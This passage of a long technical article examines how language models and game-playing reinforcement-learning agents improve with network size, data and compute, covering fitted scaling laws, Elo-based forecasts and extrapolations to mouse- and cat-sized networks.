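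A more serious problem lies in the formula itself, which adds a penalty for size to a penalty for data as if neither depended on the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two interact: increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects add up to. The formula therefore does well when size and data are in balance and errs when one is far out of proportion to the other. Their remedy is to raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k before adding the floor:

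L(N, D) = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. Videau and colleagues fitted both versions to the smaller models in their own set of training runs, then predicted three larger ones with 6 to 11 billion parameters. Hoffmann's version was off by 5.2 percent on average and theirs by 0.7 percent. On a second set, with test models of up to 25 billion parameters, the errors were nearly the same (2.5 percent against 2.3).

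An error of a few percent matters because the predicted step from mouse to cat is only 3.7 percent. Marin's error of 0.2 percent is small enough for measuring such a step, but an error of 5.2 percent is larger than the step itself.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter in the table above also depends on the choice of formula. At the largest budgets, Videau's two formulas recommend ratios that differ by a factor of a hundred, and the new formula follows the measured optimum more closely. If the goal is the best use of compute, a cat-sized network could therefore need a quite different amount of data from 32 trillion tokens.

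### When the text runs out

The calculations so far assume that the network never sees the same text twice. Enough text exists for the smaller estimate of a cat brain. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The largest estimate would require 170 trillion tokens, about five times as many.

A developer who runs short can go through the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that this helps, though each further pass helps less, and extended Hoffmann's formula to cover it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes how the extension works. It replaces D, the number of tokens, with the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

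D′ = U × [1 + k(1 − e^(−r/k))]

Here U is the amount of distinct text and r is the number of passes after the first. The constant k, which is unrelated to the exponent in Videau's formula, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. D′ never exceeds (1 + k) × U, however large r becomes.

If k is 15, close to what the original experiments gave, four passes through 8 trillion tokens are worth about 30 trillion fresh ones, nearly enough for the cat-sized network. Sixteen passes through 2 trillion are worth only 21 trillion. The limit for 2 trillion distinct tokens is 32 trillion, so the network would need endless repetition to reach the amount in the table, and it could not reach that amount with fewer distinct tokens.

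In Hoffmann's formula, more parameters always lower the loss, so it also leaves out overfitting, in which a network memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that performance suffers when a network is too large for its data, and that a network eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid this.

Newer laws are designed to handle repeated text better, but none has been tested near mouse size. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits its law to networks of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicts the loss of networks up to 20 times larger, some of which had gone through their text 64 times. Its typical error is about 8 percent, twice the change in loss from mouse size to cat size, though the paper describes the law as transferring cleanly. *InfoLaw* (2026), which also takes the quality of the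 text into account, is much more accurate, with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Networks that use a few parameters at a time

Hoffmann's formula describes dense networks, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture of experts, N could mean the total or the active parameter count, and the formula gives very different results for the two.

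*DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that happens to match the cat in the table almost exactly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and trained on 33 trillion tokens, but only 49 billion of its parameters are active for each token. That puts its pretraining compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of what the dense cat would need. If all its parameters counted in full, the re-fitted formula would give a loss of 1.87, the same as for the cat. If only the active ones counted, it would give 1.93, about the same as for the mouse. (DeepSeek's text differs from Hoffmann's, so neither number is a forecast for the real model.)

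Experiments on sparse networks suggest that inactive parameters also contribute to performance. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) added sparsity, the share of experts that stay inactive, to the scaling law as a separate variable. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted a similar law and found that sparser networks reach a lower loss at every compute budget. As sparsity rises, the best total size increases and the best active size decreases. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a Tencent study based on 446 experiments, also found that the best active share falls as total size grows.

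With a mixture-of-experts design, a developer can add parameters to build a cat-sized network without a matching increase in compute. This does not generally make the scaling curve steeper. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) sets out conditions under which extra experts mostly change the constants in the scaling law and leave the exponents unchanged. Under those conditions, the loss is lower at every size but falls no faster as the model grows.

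Parameter count is also a poor measure of progress in sparse models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's next model, with 552 billion parameters, performs about as well as V4-Pro, which has about three times as many, partly because of better training data.

### Why a floor on loss is not a floor on ability

The cat-sized network in the table is only 0.05 above the floor, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has almost nothing left to learn or that a larger network would be pointless.

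The floor, E, is much less certain than the four decimal places in the formula suggest. Nobody has measured it directly. It is estimated together with the other constants, and the original fit gave 1.69 while the re-fit gave 1.82. Kaplan's law, which has no floor, also described the data it was fitted to well.

The floor and the slope also depend on the kind of text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the data exponent from two properties of the text alone: how fast the next token becomes easier to guess as more of the preceding text is visible, and how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. For a collection of simple children's stories, this gives an exponent of about 0.18, which matches the measured curves.

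Even if E were exactly right, the loss would still be an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular ability. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens during training and found that it tends to drop in a step, at different times for different tokens. The smooth curve is the average of many such steps, and the later ones barely change it.

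Those late steps can still matter a great deal. If a network raises the probability it gives the right token from 1 percent to 90 percent, its loss on that token falls by 4.5. If this happened to one token in 63 and nothing else changed, the average loss would fall by 0.07, which is the whole difference between the mouse-sized and the cat-sized network. Those tokens might be the answers to arithmetic problems, or the one line that makes a program work. The same 0.07 could also come from slightly better guesses about a novelist's next adjective.

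## Do game-playing agents improve predictably as they grow?

Within a single game, agents often improve predictably as they grow, if researchers rate them by how often they beat one another rather than by the points they earn. In October 2026 a Google DeepMind team forecast the strength of agents in two games from experiments that used at most a hundredth of the compute. An agent as strong as the forecast would have beaten the real one about 61 percent of the time, a modest error. But the forecasting formulas differ considerably from game to game, and they come from networks with at most a thousandth as many parameters as a mouse has synapses.

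### Why points are harder to forecast than loss

Loss measures how much probability the network gave to the right token, whatever the network's size, but a game score depends on what the designer chose to reward. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, the agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more skill than that. An agent's score can therefore rise slowly and then jump even if its skill grows steadily, and extrapolating from the early scores will miss the jump.

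An agent also produces its own training data, so one that never reaches the second level of a game learns nothing about that level. A language model, by contrast, trains on the same text regardless of its ability.

The usual way round the first problem is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected score per game (counting a draw as half a win) is:

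1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 means 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. If ratings rise by the same amount each time the network grows tenfold, strength follows a power law in size.

### Hex on larger and larger boards

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Elo to study agents that play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents learned by a version of AlphaZero's method, in which a network proposes moves, a search looks ahead to improve on them, and the network trains on the resulting self-play games.

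Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Their networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 8 million parameters. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the agents at intervals during training and played the copies for each board size against one another, with 1,024 matches per pair.

On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part, an agent with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70 percent of the time, which Jones rounds to two thirds. Its chance of winning would be exactly two thirds if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won. Jones finds the resemblance intriguing but treats it as a coincidence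 until someone sees it in other games.

Increasing the width of the board by one multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Going from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9 should therefore take about 7⁴, or 2,400, times the compute. Curves that Jones fitted only to small boards predicted results on larger boards well, and the error shrank quickly as more small boards went into the fit. A mammal-sized agent would presumably face a harder world than XLand as well as having a larger network, so it is relevant that, at least in Hex, the extra compute needed for a harder problem was predictable.

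A network with 500,000 parameters can already play Hex perfectly on a 9 × 9 board, so one the size of a mouse's brain could not play any better. Playing strength also depends on how much the agent searches during play. On the same board, an agent trained with ten times the compute could match its earlier rating with a fifteenth of the search.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Jones varied network depth, network width and training length together, so the Hex law describes the effect of compute rather than size. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, isolated the effect of size. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which a player places a piece and then rotates a quarter of the board. The networks had between 4 and 256 neurons in each hidden layer, and the largest Connect Four network had about 230,000 parameters.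 They trained six agents of each size until more training would have added little.

Playing strength grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. A network with ten times the parameters was rated about 350 Elo higher, which gives it an expected score of 88 percent against the smaller network. The Connect Four trend held until the agents came within 10 Elo of a program that plays perfectly.

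With limited compute, and with the best network size for each budget, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. The two laws together show how large the network should be. If strength is proportional to N^0.88 and also to C^0.55, where N is the number of parameters and C the compute, then:

N is proportional to C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62

Ten times the compute therefore calls for a network about four times larger. The results for the two games are surprisingly close, given that a Pentago player may have 288 possible moves and a Connect Four player at most seven. Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games may share exponents. If their trend held at the compute DeepMind spent on AlphaZero and its Go-playing predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, those networks should have been up to a hundred times larger. But they add that chess and Go may follow a different law, and so may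 the different type of network DeepMind used.

Elo tracked network size much more closely than a measure resembling a language model's loss did. Neumann and Gros tested how accurately their Connect Four networks predicted the winner from positions in random games. The prediction error hardly changed with size, although the larger networks played far better.

### Games without an opponent

Many of the games on which researchers train agents, like most of what an animal does, are not contests between two players. Hilton and colleagues replaced points with intrinsic performance, which they define as the least compute needed to train a network of the same type, of any size, to the same average score. If an agent averages 15 points, and training a network to that average takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP, the agent's intrinsic performance is 10¹⁵ FLOP. Measuring performance in compute accounts for some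 points being harder to earn than others.

On this scale, results from several games fit a formula much like the one for language models:

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps the agent has taken. The other letters are constants for each game. As in Hoffmann's formula, one term is the penalty for a small network and the other is the penalty for too little experience. The best network size grows as compute to the power 1/(1 + a/b). In the hard version of StarPilot, a is 0.453 and b is 0.533, so the exponent is 0.54.

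Hilton and colleagues fitted the formula to three video games in easy and hard versions, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task in which the agent earns a reward for naming a handwritten digit. The exponent for the best size was 0.40 to 0.65 in the three video games when they varied the network's width, about 0.76 in Dota 2, and 0.66 to 0.80 in the digit task. They think it might be near 0.5 everywhere if measured carefully enough, but their results do not settle this. They took readings at different points of a single training run, which is less accurate than a separate run for each budget, and scores in reinforcement learning vary a lot between runs.

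The constants in front of the power law differed even more than the exponents. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times more training on Dota 2 than on the digit task to make good use of its compute. The delay between an action and its reward may be part of the reason. In the digit task, Hilton and colleagues had the algorithm also credit each answer with rewards from later steps, which were pure noise because the answer didn't affect them. The experience needed for 99 percent accuracy grew roughly linearly with the number of steps credited. An agent whose actions are rewarded only after a long delay may therefore need far more experience than one rewarded quickly, even if its network is no larger.

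Their formula also limits how much size can help. In an infinitely wide network, only the penalty for limited experience remains. In the hard version of StarPilot, such a network would match the final score of their largest one after about half as much play. It would need about 18 million steps to average about 20 points. A person playing a slowed-down version can reach that score in a few rounds, with roughly 10,000 times less experience, though people have the great advantage of already knowing how to see. In Dota 2, where the agent receives the game state as structured data, the estimated gap is smaller, between 100 and 1,000 times.

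Intrinsic performance does not let us predict the score an agent will reach with a larger compute budget. A forecast of 10²⁰ FLOP of intrinsic performance means only that the agent will be as good as the best agent that 10²⁰ FLOP can train, and nobody knows how good that is until someone has trained one. Hilton and colleagues could therefore estimate how large a network should be at a given compute budget, but not how well it would play.

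### A forecast tested at a hundred times the compute

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extended Elo ratings to single-player games, which let them forecast agents' performance. They had every agent play the same 1,024 set-aside versions of each game. For each pair of agents, they treated each version as a match, won by the agent that scored more points. They then computed ratings from these results and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

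The two games were StarPilot and Craftax. In Craftax, the agent explores a world, gathers resources and fights its way down through a series of levels. The algorithm was A2C, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward to expect. Actions that turn out better than the estimate become more likely.

Zheng and colleagues first searched for the best settings at several small compute budgets, trying seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on networks of four sizes at each budget. They then fitted power laws to the settings that did well. Laws fitted to budgets of up to 10¹⁶ FLOP predicted settings for 10¹⁷ FLOP that did nearly as well as the best found by trial, scoring 32.0 points against 32.3 in StarPilot and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax.

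They then used these laws to set up a second series of experiments on network size. At each of five compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, they trained networks of different widths ten times each and found the width with the highest rating. They measured size by operations per frame (one step of the game) rather than by parameters, because networks that process images use the same parameter at many places in a picture.

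The table shows the laws fitted to those five budgets and how well they forecast ratings at 10 and 100 times the largest budget.

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Elo gained for ten times the compute | 241 | 224 |
| Exponent for the best size | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Forecast Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Actual Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Forecast Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 2,267 |
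| Actual Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,312 | 2,186 |

With an exponent of 0.43 or 0.44, the best network for ten times the compute is about 2.7 times larger and trains on about 3.7 times as much play. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the law overestimated the best size by 31 percent in StarPilot and by 3 percent in Craftax. The StarPilot agent of the predicted size was still only 8 Elo weaker than the best one. Similar forecasts of average points failed. In StarPilot, the line fitted the small runs but missed the larger ones, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs.

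The Craftax agent trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP scored 54.0 percent on the benchmark, compared with the previous best published result of 20.6 percent. But it played 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent played 4 billion, so its higher score is not evidence that it learned faster from experience.

The forecasts look less reliable at the largest compute budget. At 10¹⁸ FLOP one was too high and the other too low, but at 10¹⁹ both were about 80 Elo points too high. For agents of the predicted size, this tenfold increase in compute added 210 Elo in StarPilot, close to the expected 241, but only 123 of the expected 224 in Craftax. Performance may be starting to improve more slowly than the trend predicts, or the single size the team tried at 10¹⁹ may not have been the best one.

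An Elo forecast is also of little use for predicting what an agent will do. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rating is relative to the other agents in the pool and has no direct connection to the task. A rise of 224 points means the new agent would outscore the old one on about 78 percent of the test versions. It could do so by opening a new level or by doing familiar things slightly more reliably.

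### When the best size fell

The smooth Craftax line omits a range of smaller compute budgets. Zheng and colleagues compared two networks in that range, and the larger one did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. The best size therefore fell for a while as compute rose. Stopping the comparison at 3 × 10¹⁴ would have led to the wrong conclusion about larger networks.

Zheng and colleagues think a detail of the game is the cause. On most levels, the agent has to defeat eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level, the door is always open, but it is in the middle of a mountain and hard to reach. Agents first learn to fight, which is easier and earns rewards. Later they learn to reach the door, and they stop fighting because they no longer need to. An agent that replaces one skill with another needs no extra network capacity, and a smaller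 network can process more frames with the same compute, so the smaller network performs better for a time.

The agents' records support this account. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOP, agents of every size hardly ever entered the second level. At 3 × 10¹⁴, they entered it more often and fought less. The account remains a conjecture because Zheng and colleagues did not change the game to test it, for instance by locking the first door as well.

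They compare the effect to ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues described in *Ray Interference* (2019). It occurs when learning one skill disrupts another and the agent is also slower to learn skills it rarely succeeds at.

Schaul and colleagues worked this out for an agent with two situations and two possible actions, where a different action is right in each situation. Let p be the chance that it acts correctly in the first situation and q the chance in the second. Because the two situations share a parameter, p changes at the rate:

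2p²(1 − p)² − p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

The first term is what the agent gains from practice in the first situation, and the second is what it loses through the shared parameter. Exchanging p and q gives the rate for the second situation. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, then p changes at a rate of −0.006 and q at +0.10, so the stronger skill improves while the weaker one gets worse. Once the agent has mastered the second situation, the loss through the shared parameter fades, but by then p is so low that the agent almost never tries the right action in the first situation and so almost never gets a reward to learn from. Its overall score stays flat for a long time before it rises again. With eight situations, the agents passed through several such plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

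When Schaul and colleagues instead told the agent the right answer every time, the plateaus disappeared, although the two skills still interfered with each other. This is a reason to expect smoother curves from pretraining, which always supplies the correct next token. An agent in XLand, by contrast, has to discover what earns points in each of hundreds of thousands of games, all competing for one network.

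Oware and Checkers showed a different reversal, in which ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell at the largest sizes. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, traced this to the way the games end. Players of both games remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, so the same few endings recur often in training. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up and few late positions recur. The larger Oware networks predicted the endings better but the openings worse, and the largest one learned the openings early in training but later lost much of that ability. Better predictions of the endings don't make up for this, because a search can solve a nearly empty board without much help from the network. The explanation is incomplete, though, because removing the late positions from training did not fix the problem.

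Zheng and colleagues conclude from the Craftax reversal that a single law may not hold across arbitrary environments. A law fitted in one game depends on that game's rules and rewards as well as on the network. Even within one game, a smooth trend over a hundredfold range of compute does not rule out another reversal at higher compute, when the agent reaches a part of the game where its old skills no longer earn rewards.

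### From the XLand agent to a mouse

A sample calculation shows how much such laws leave open. Suppose that the XLand agent, with its 3.5 million parameters, was the best size for its compute, and that the Craftax exponent of 0.43 applies to it. The smaller estimate for a whole mouse brain is 140 billion synapses, which is 40,000 times as many. If the best size grows as compute to the power 0.43, the compute has to grow as size to the power 1/0.43:

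40,000^(1/0.43) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰

Ho estimates that one XLand agent took about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so a mouse-sized agent would take about 10³² FLOP. A language model of the same size, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need only about one 50-millionth as much. The mouse-sized agent would also need over a million times as much experience as the XLand agent, or about a billion years of play at XLand's pace of 900 steps in two minutes.

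These figures should not be taken as a forecast. The result depends enormously on the exponent, as the following table shows.

| Exponent for the best size | Where it comes from | Compute needed, as a multiple of the XLand agent's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | FruitBot, easy version (Hilton and colleagues) | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.43 | Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.50 | Language models (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
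| 0.62 | Connect Four (Neumann and Gros) | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 0.76 | Dota 2 (Hilton and colleagues) | 1 × 10⁶ |

The highest and lowest rows differ by a factor of about 300,000, and nobody knows which row, if any, is right for XLand. Hilton and colleagues give the same warning about biological anchors, which use the size or computation of a brain to estimate what an AI system will need. These forecasts extend the law for the best size over such a large range that a small error in the exponent changes the answer completely.

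The calculation also applies the Craftax exponent to a different algorithm. DeepMind trained its agents with a task filter and over several generations. Zheng and colleagues did neither, and they say that other algorithms may scale differently.

Zheng's law measures size in operations per frame, which grow in proportion to parameters only if the network's design stays the same. An agent that sees through a camera, as in XLand, may use each parameter in hundreds of operations per frame.

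The starting point is doubtful too. Dividing Ho's compute estimate by the XLand agent's 200 billion steps gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per frame. For the same compute, the StarPilot law gives a similar best size, 1.4 × 10¹⁰, but the Craftax law gives 8 × 10⁸. If the Craftax law is right, the XLand agent was about 15 times too large for its training, and the compute for a mouse-sized agent would be about 500 times higher still.

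Zheng and colleagues fitted the exponent over a hundredfold range of compute and tested it at ten times the top of that range. The calculation extrapolates it nearly eleven orders of magnitude further. The networks used to fit the other laws are also far smaller than a mammal's brain. The parameter counts in the table below are calculated from the layer widths or operations per frame that each study reports, and the last column compares them with the mouse brain's 140 billion synapses.

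| Study and game | Largest network | A mouse-sized network is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Neumann and Gros, Connect Four | 230,000 parameters | 600,000 times |
| Jones, Hex | 8 million | 17,000 times |
| Zheng and colleagues, Craftax | 12 million | 12,000 times |
| Hilton and colleagues, Dota 2 | 134 million | 1,000 times |

For a cat-sized network of 1.6 trillion parameters, the gap in every row would be about 11 times larger. Even the Dota 2 figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the fitted law for the best network size in that game covers only networks of up to 2 million parameters. Training runs also used little compute. The largest run by Zheng and colleagues used about 1/240 of the compute that Ho estimated for a single XLand agent.

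## Why did larger networks often fail to help game-playing agents, and what changed?

Larger networks often failed to help because an agent that learns by trial and error produces its own training data and, in many algorithms, its own training targets, so a bigger network could fit mistakes more closely. Since 2023, researchers have gotten larger networks to help by giving agents more varied tasks, a small teacher to imitate at the start, or targets that depend less on the network's own guesses. These agents still had fewer than a billion parameters. Developers used reinforcement learning on networks the size of a mammal's brain only when they applied it to language models already trained on text.

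### The largest agents before 2023

Two of the largest agents of the time played video games at a professional level. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters but used only 55 million during play (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, had about 159 million (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Each had roughly a thousandth as many parameters as a mouse's brain has synapses, based on the lower estimate of 140 billion synapses.

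OpenAI spent about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP on OpenAI Five, nearly as much as Ho estimated for all the XLand agents together. GPT-3 took about five times as much compute, but its network was 1,100 times larger. OpenAI used its compute for more play rather than a larger network. The agent trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and learned from batches of up to 3 million time steps. It also needed no parameters for vision, because it received the state of the game as a list of numbers. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0.

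AlphaStar first learned by imitating people in 971,000 recorded games, which placed it above 84 percent of ranked human players. Reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8 percent. In a simplified version of the training, agents without any human data reached an Elo rating of 149, agents that only imitated reached 936, and the full method reached 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground troops does worse when it first tries aircraft, and is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps it takes to build aircraft and use them well.

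A bigger network could make other agents perform worse. MuZero Reanalyze, a DeepMind program that keeps relearning from its old games, got worse on some tasks as its network grew. So did a plain version of soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots.

### How a bigger network can do worse

An agent produces its own training data, so the data change as it learns. Once it can reach a new level of a game, it sees scenes it has never trained on, and it may see the earlier ones less often. The network has to fit the new data without losing what it learned from the old.

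Many algorithms also train the network towards its own estimates. The network estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward that should follow. The algorithm could wait until the end of the game to see the real total, but that is slow, and the total depends heavily on luck. A common shortcut is:

target = reward now + γ × (highest estimated value in the next situation)

The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose two actions in the next situation are both worth 10, and each estimate is off by 1, up or down with equal chance. Three times in four, at least one estimate is 11, and the formula uses it. The formula's average value is therefore 10.5, which makes the target about half a point too high. The estimate for the previous situation includes this error and adds its own. With γ at 0.99 and a long enough chain of situations, the errors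 build up to about 50 points.

Real algorithms have safeguards (soft actor-critic uses the lower of two estimates), but the targets are still partly guesses. A larger network can fit them more closely, including their errors. Soon after the XLand announcement, *Proposal* had already suggested that learning from their own estimates and having to explore might complicate scaling laws for agents.

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents may fit their earliest experience so closely that they learn poorly from later experience. Periodically resetting the last layers of the network, while keeping the stored experience, improved the results. The partly reset network could learn more from that experience than the old one had, so the stored experience was not the problem.

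### What AdA needed before size paid

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA ("adaptive agent"), DeepMind's successor to the 2021 XLand agents. DeepMind added rules to XLand that the agent often cannot see. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent gets several trials at each task, with each trial lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory does not, so it can use the early trials to learn how the rules work. Its parameters stay fixed throughout the test.

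The team trained seven networks with 41 million to 533 million parameters. They scored each network's reward as a fraction of the reward earned by a copy of AdA that had extra training on the test tasks. With a single trial, the median score rose from about 0.49 for the smallest network to about 0.65 for the largest. With 13 trials, it rose from about 0.77 to 0.95. Size helped most with learning during the test, since the largest network closed about a third of the smallest network's gap to the reference score on the first attempt and nearly four fifths of it after practice.

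A longer memory also helped more when the agent had more trials. But Bauer and colleagues varied memory in only one of the smaller networks, with 76 million parameters, so their results do not show whether larger networks make better use of it. Scores on five trials, which together last at most 1,500 steps, kept improving as the memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though 1,800 steps already covered the whole test. The team thinks it is easier for the network to use stored activity directly than to rely on older information that reaches it only through later steps.

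Larger networks also gained more from varied training. When the team enlarged the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion, scores rose for networks with 76 million and 175 million parameters, and rose more for the larger one. In another experiment, agents trained only in an empty room did worse above 112 million parameters, while agents trained in thousands of different landscapes kept improving up to 175 million, the largest size in that comparison. This fits the idea that larger networks need more varied environments, but the two groups also learned from different teachers, and the team says it cannot separate the two effects.

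The largest network needed a teacher to do well. Trained from scratch, it did much worse than a network with a seventh as many parameters, but it clearly overtook that network after spending its first 4 billion frames imitating a trained copy of it. A teacher of the same size as the student also helped, even when the teacher's experience was counted in the student's total. Bauer and colleagues speculate that the student avoids bad habits that a network picks up early in training, much as Nikishin's resets undo them.

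All the size comparisons gave every network the same number of training steps, so the larger ones used more compute. With equal compute, the smallest network could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion, and a mid-sized network with 141 million parameters did best. That result may reflect the software more than the networks. The largest network needed four times as much compute as the smallest to learn from a frame, but 37 times as much to choose an action, and the team suspects poor optimisation caused the larger increase. When they counted only the compute used for learning, larger networks still did better.

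AdA adapted about as fast as people did on 30 hand-made tasks. It failed one of them that people could solve, in which two objects vanish if the player touches them, so the player has to push them together with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The version of AdA tested had about 100 times as many parameters as Hobbhahn estimated for the 2021 agent, but like that agent at its chasm, it failed on a problem that its training had hardly covered.

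### Better targets

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) presents DreamerV3, an agent that learns mostly by prediction. About 90 percent of its parameters belong to a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will see and what reward it will get. A second network learns to choose actions in sequences that the world model generates, and a third estimates how much reward will follow. In the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, larger versions of DreamerV3 learned faster and scored higher, across sizes from 8 million to 200 million parameters.

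Results from two games may not hold in others, but they have a plausible explanation. Most of DreamerV3's parameters are in its world model, where the training targets are things that really happened, so they learn much as a language model's parameters do. Only the small remainder learns from targets built from its own estimates.

Other researchers kept those targets and looked for settings under which a large network could use them. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, found that small networks estimated values less accurately when each update used a larger batch of experience, but large networks did not have this problem. Their explanation is that a larger batch makes a network fit its own targets more closely, which harms a small network because its targets are poor, but is safe for a large network because its targets are better.

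A bigger network can hurt an agent by fitting its targets more closely, but it may also improve the targets, and which effect is larger depends on settings such as the batch size. An experiment that enlarges the network without adjusting these settings can therefore make size look useless when the settings are the problem.

A network's depth can matter as well as its total size. Most earlier agents used networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) tested networks of up to 1,024 layers. Its agents received no rewards or demonstrations. They learned to reach goals through contrastive learning, in which the network learns to distinguish situations that followed an action from those that did not. Deeper networks did between 2 and 50 times better, depending on the task. Here too, the targets come from recorded events and not from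 the network's estimates of future reward. But the tasks were all simulated movement and handling of objects, so the result does not show how much depth would help in a game like StarCraft.

### Imitation on a larger scale

An agent that imitates recorded behaviour avoids most of these difficulties because it does not have to explore, and the recording contains the correct action for each moment.

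*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network with 1.18 billion parameters that plays Atari games, controls simulated bodies, stacks blocks with a real robot arm, captions images and chats. DeepMind turned images, text, joint positions and button presses into tokens, and trained the network to predict the text and the actions. Most of the data came from specialist agents that had learned their tasks by reinforcement learning. On a scale where a random player gets 0 and the specialist gets 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

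Reed and colleagues also trained versions of Gato with 79 million and 364 million parameters. Larger versions did better with the same amount of training data. They kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. Gato trained on about 520 billion tokens. At the language-model ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough for a network of 26 billion parameters, though nobody has shown that the ratio holds for this mixture of data.

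Learning many tasks at once had mixed effects. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. Gato's developers think this suggests that a larger Gato would do better. But Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training data, so the specialist's advantage may come partly from more Atari training. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concludes that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network among its tasks.

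Training on other tasks did not always help with a new one either. Reed and colleagues excluded four tasks from pretraining, then trained networks with 364 million parameters on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Pretraining on all the other data helped most with balancing a pole and a simulated assembly task. In the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than any of the pretrained ones, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data.

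Pearce and colleagues, whose 2025 study found power laws for agents and world models, also worked out how best to divide extra compute between data and network size when training a network to imitate human players. Most of it should go toward more data if the network receives the picture as tokens, but toward a larger network if a network designed for images processes the picture first. These laws forecast prediction error, though, and a low error does not guarantee that an agent will win its games.

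### Whose intelligence is it?

In an online discussion of Gato, one critic argued that scaling it up would also mean scaling up its demonstrations, and that most of the resulting intelligence would come from the demonstrations rather than the algorithm. The critic expected larger versions to improve steadily and predictably, but expected agents that experiment, plan in simulation and adjust themselves to eventually improve faster.

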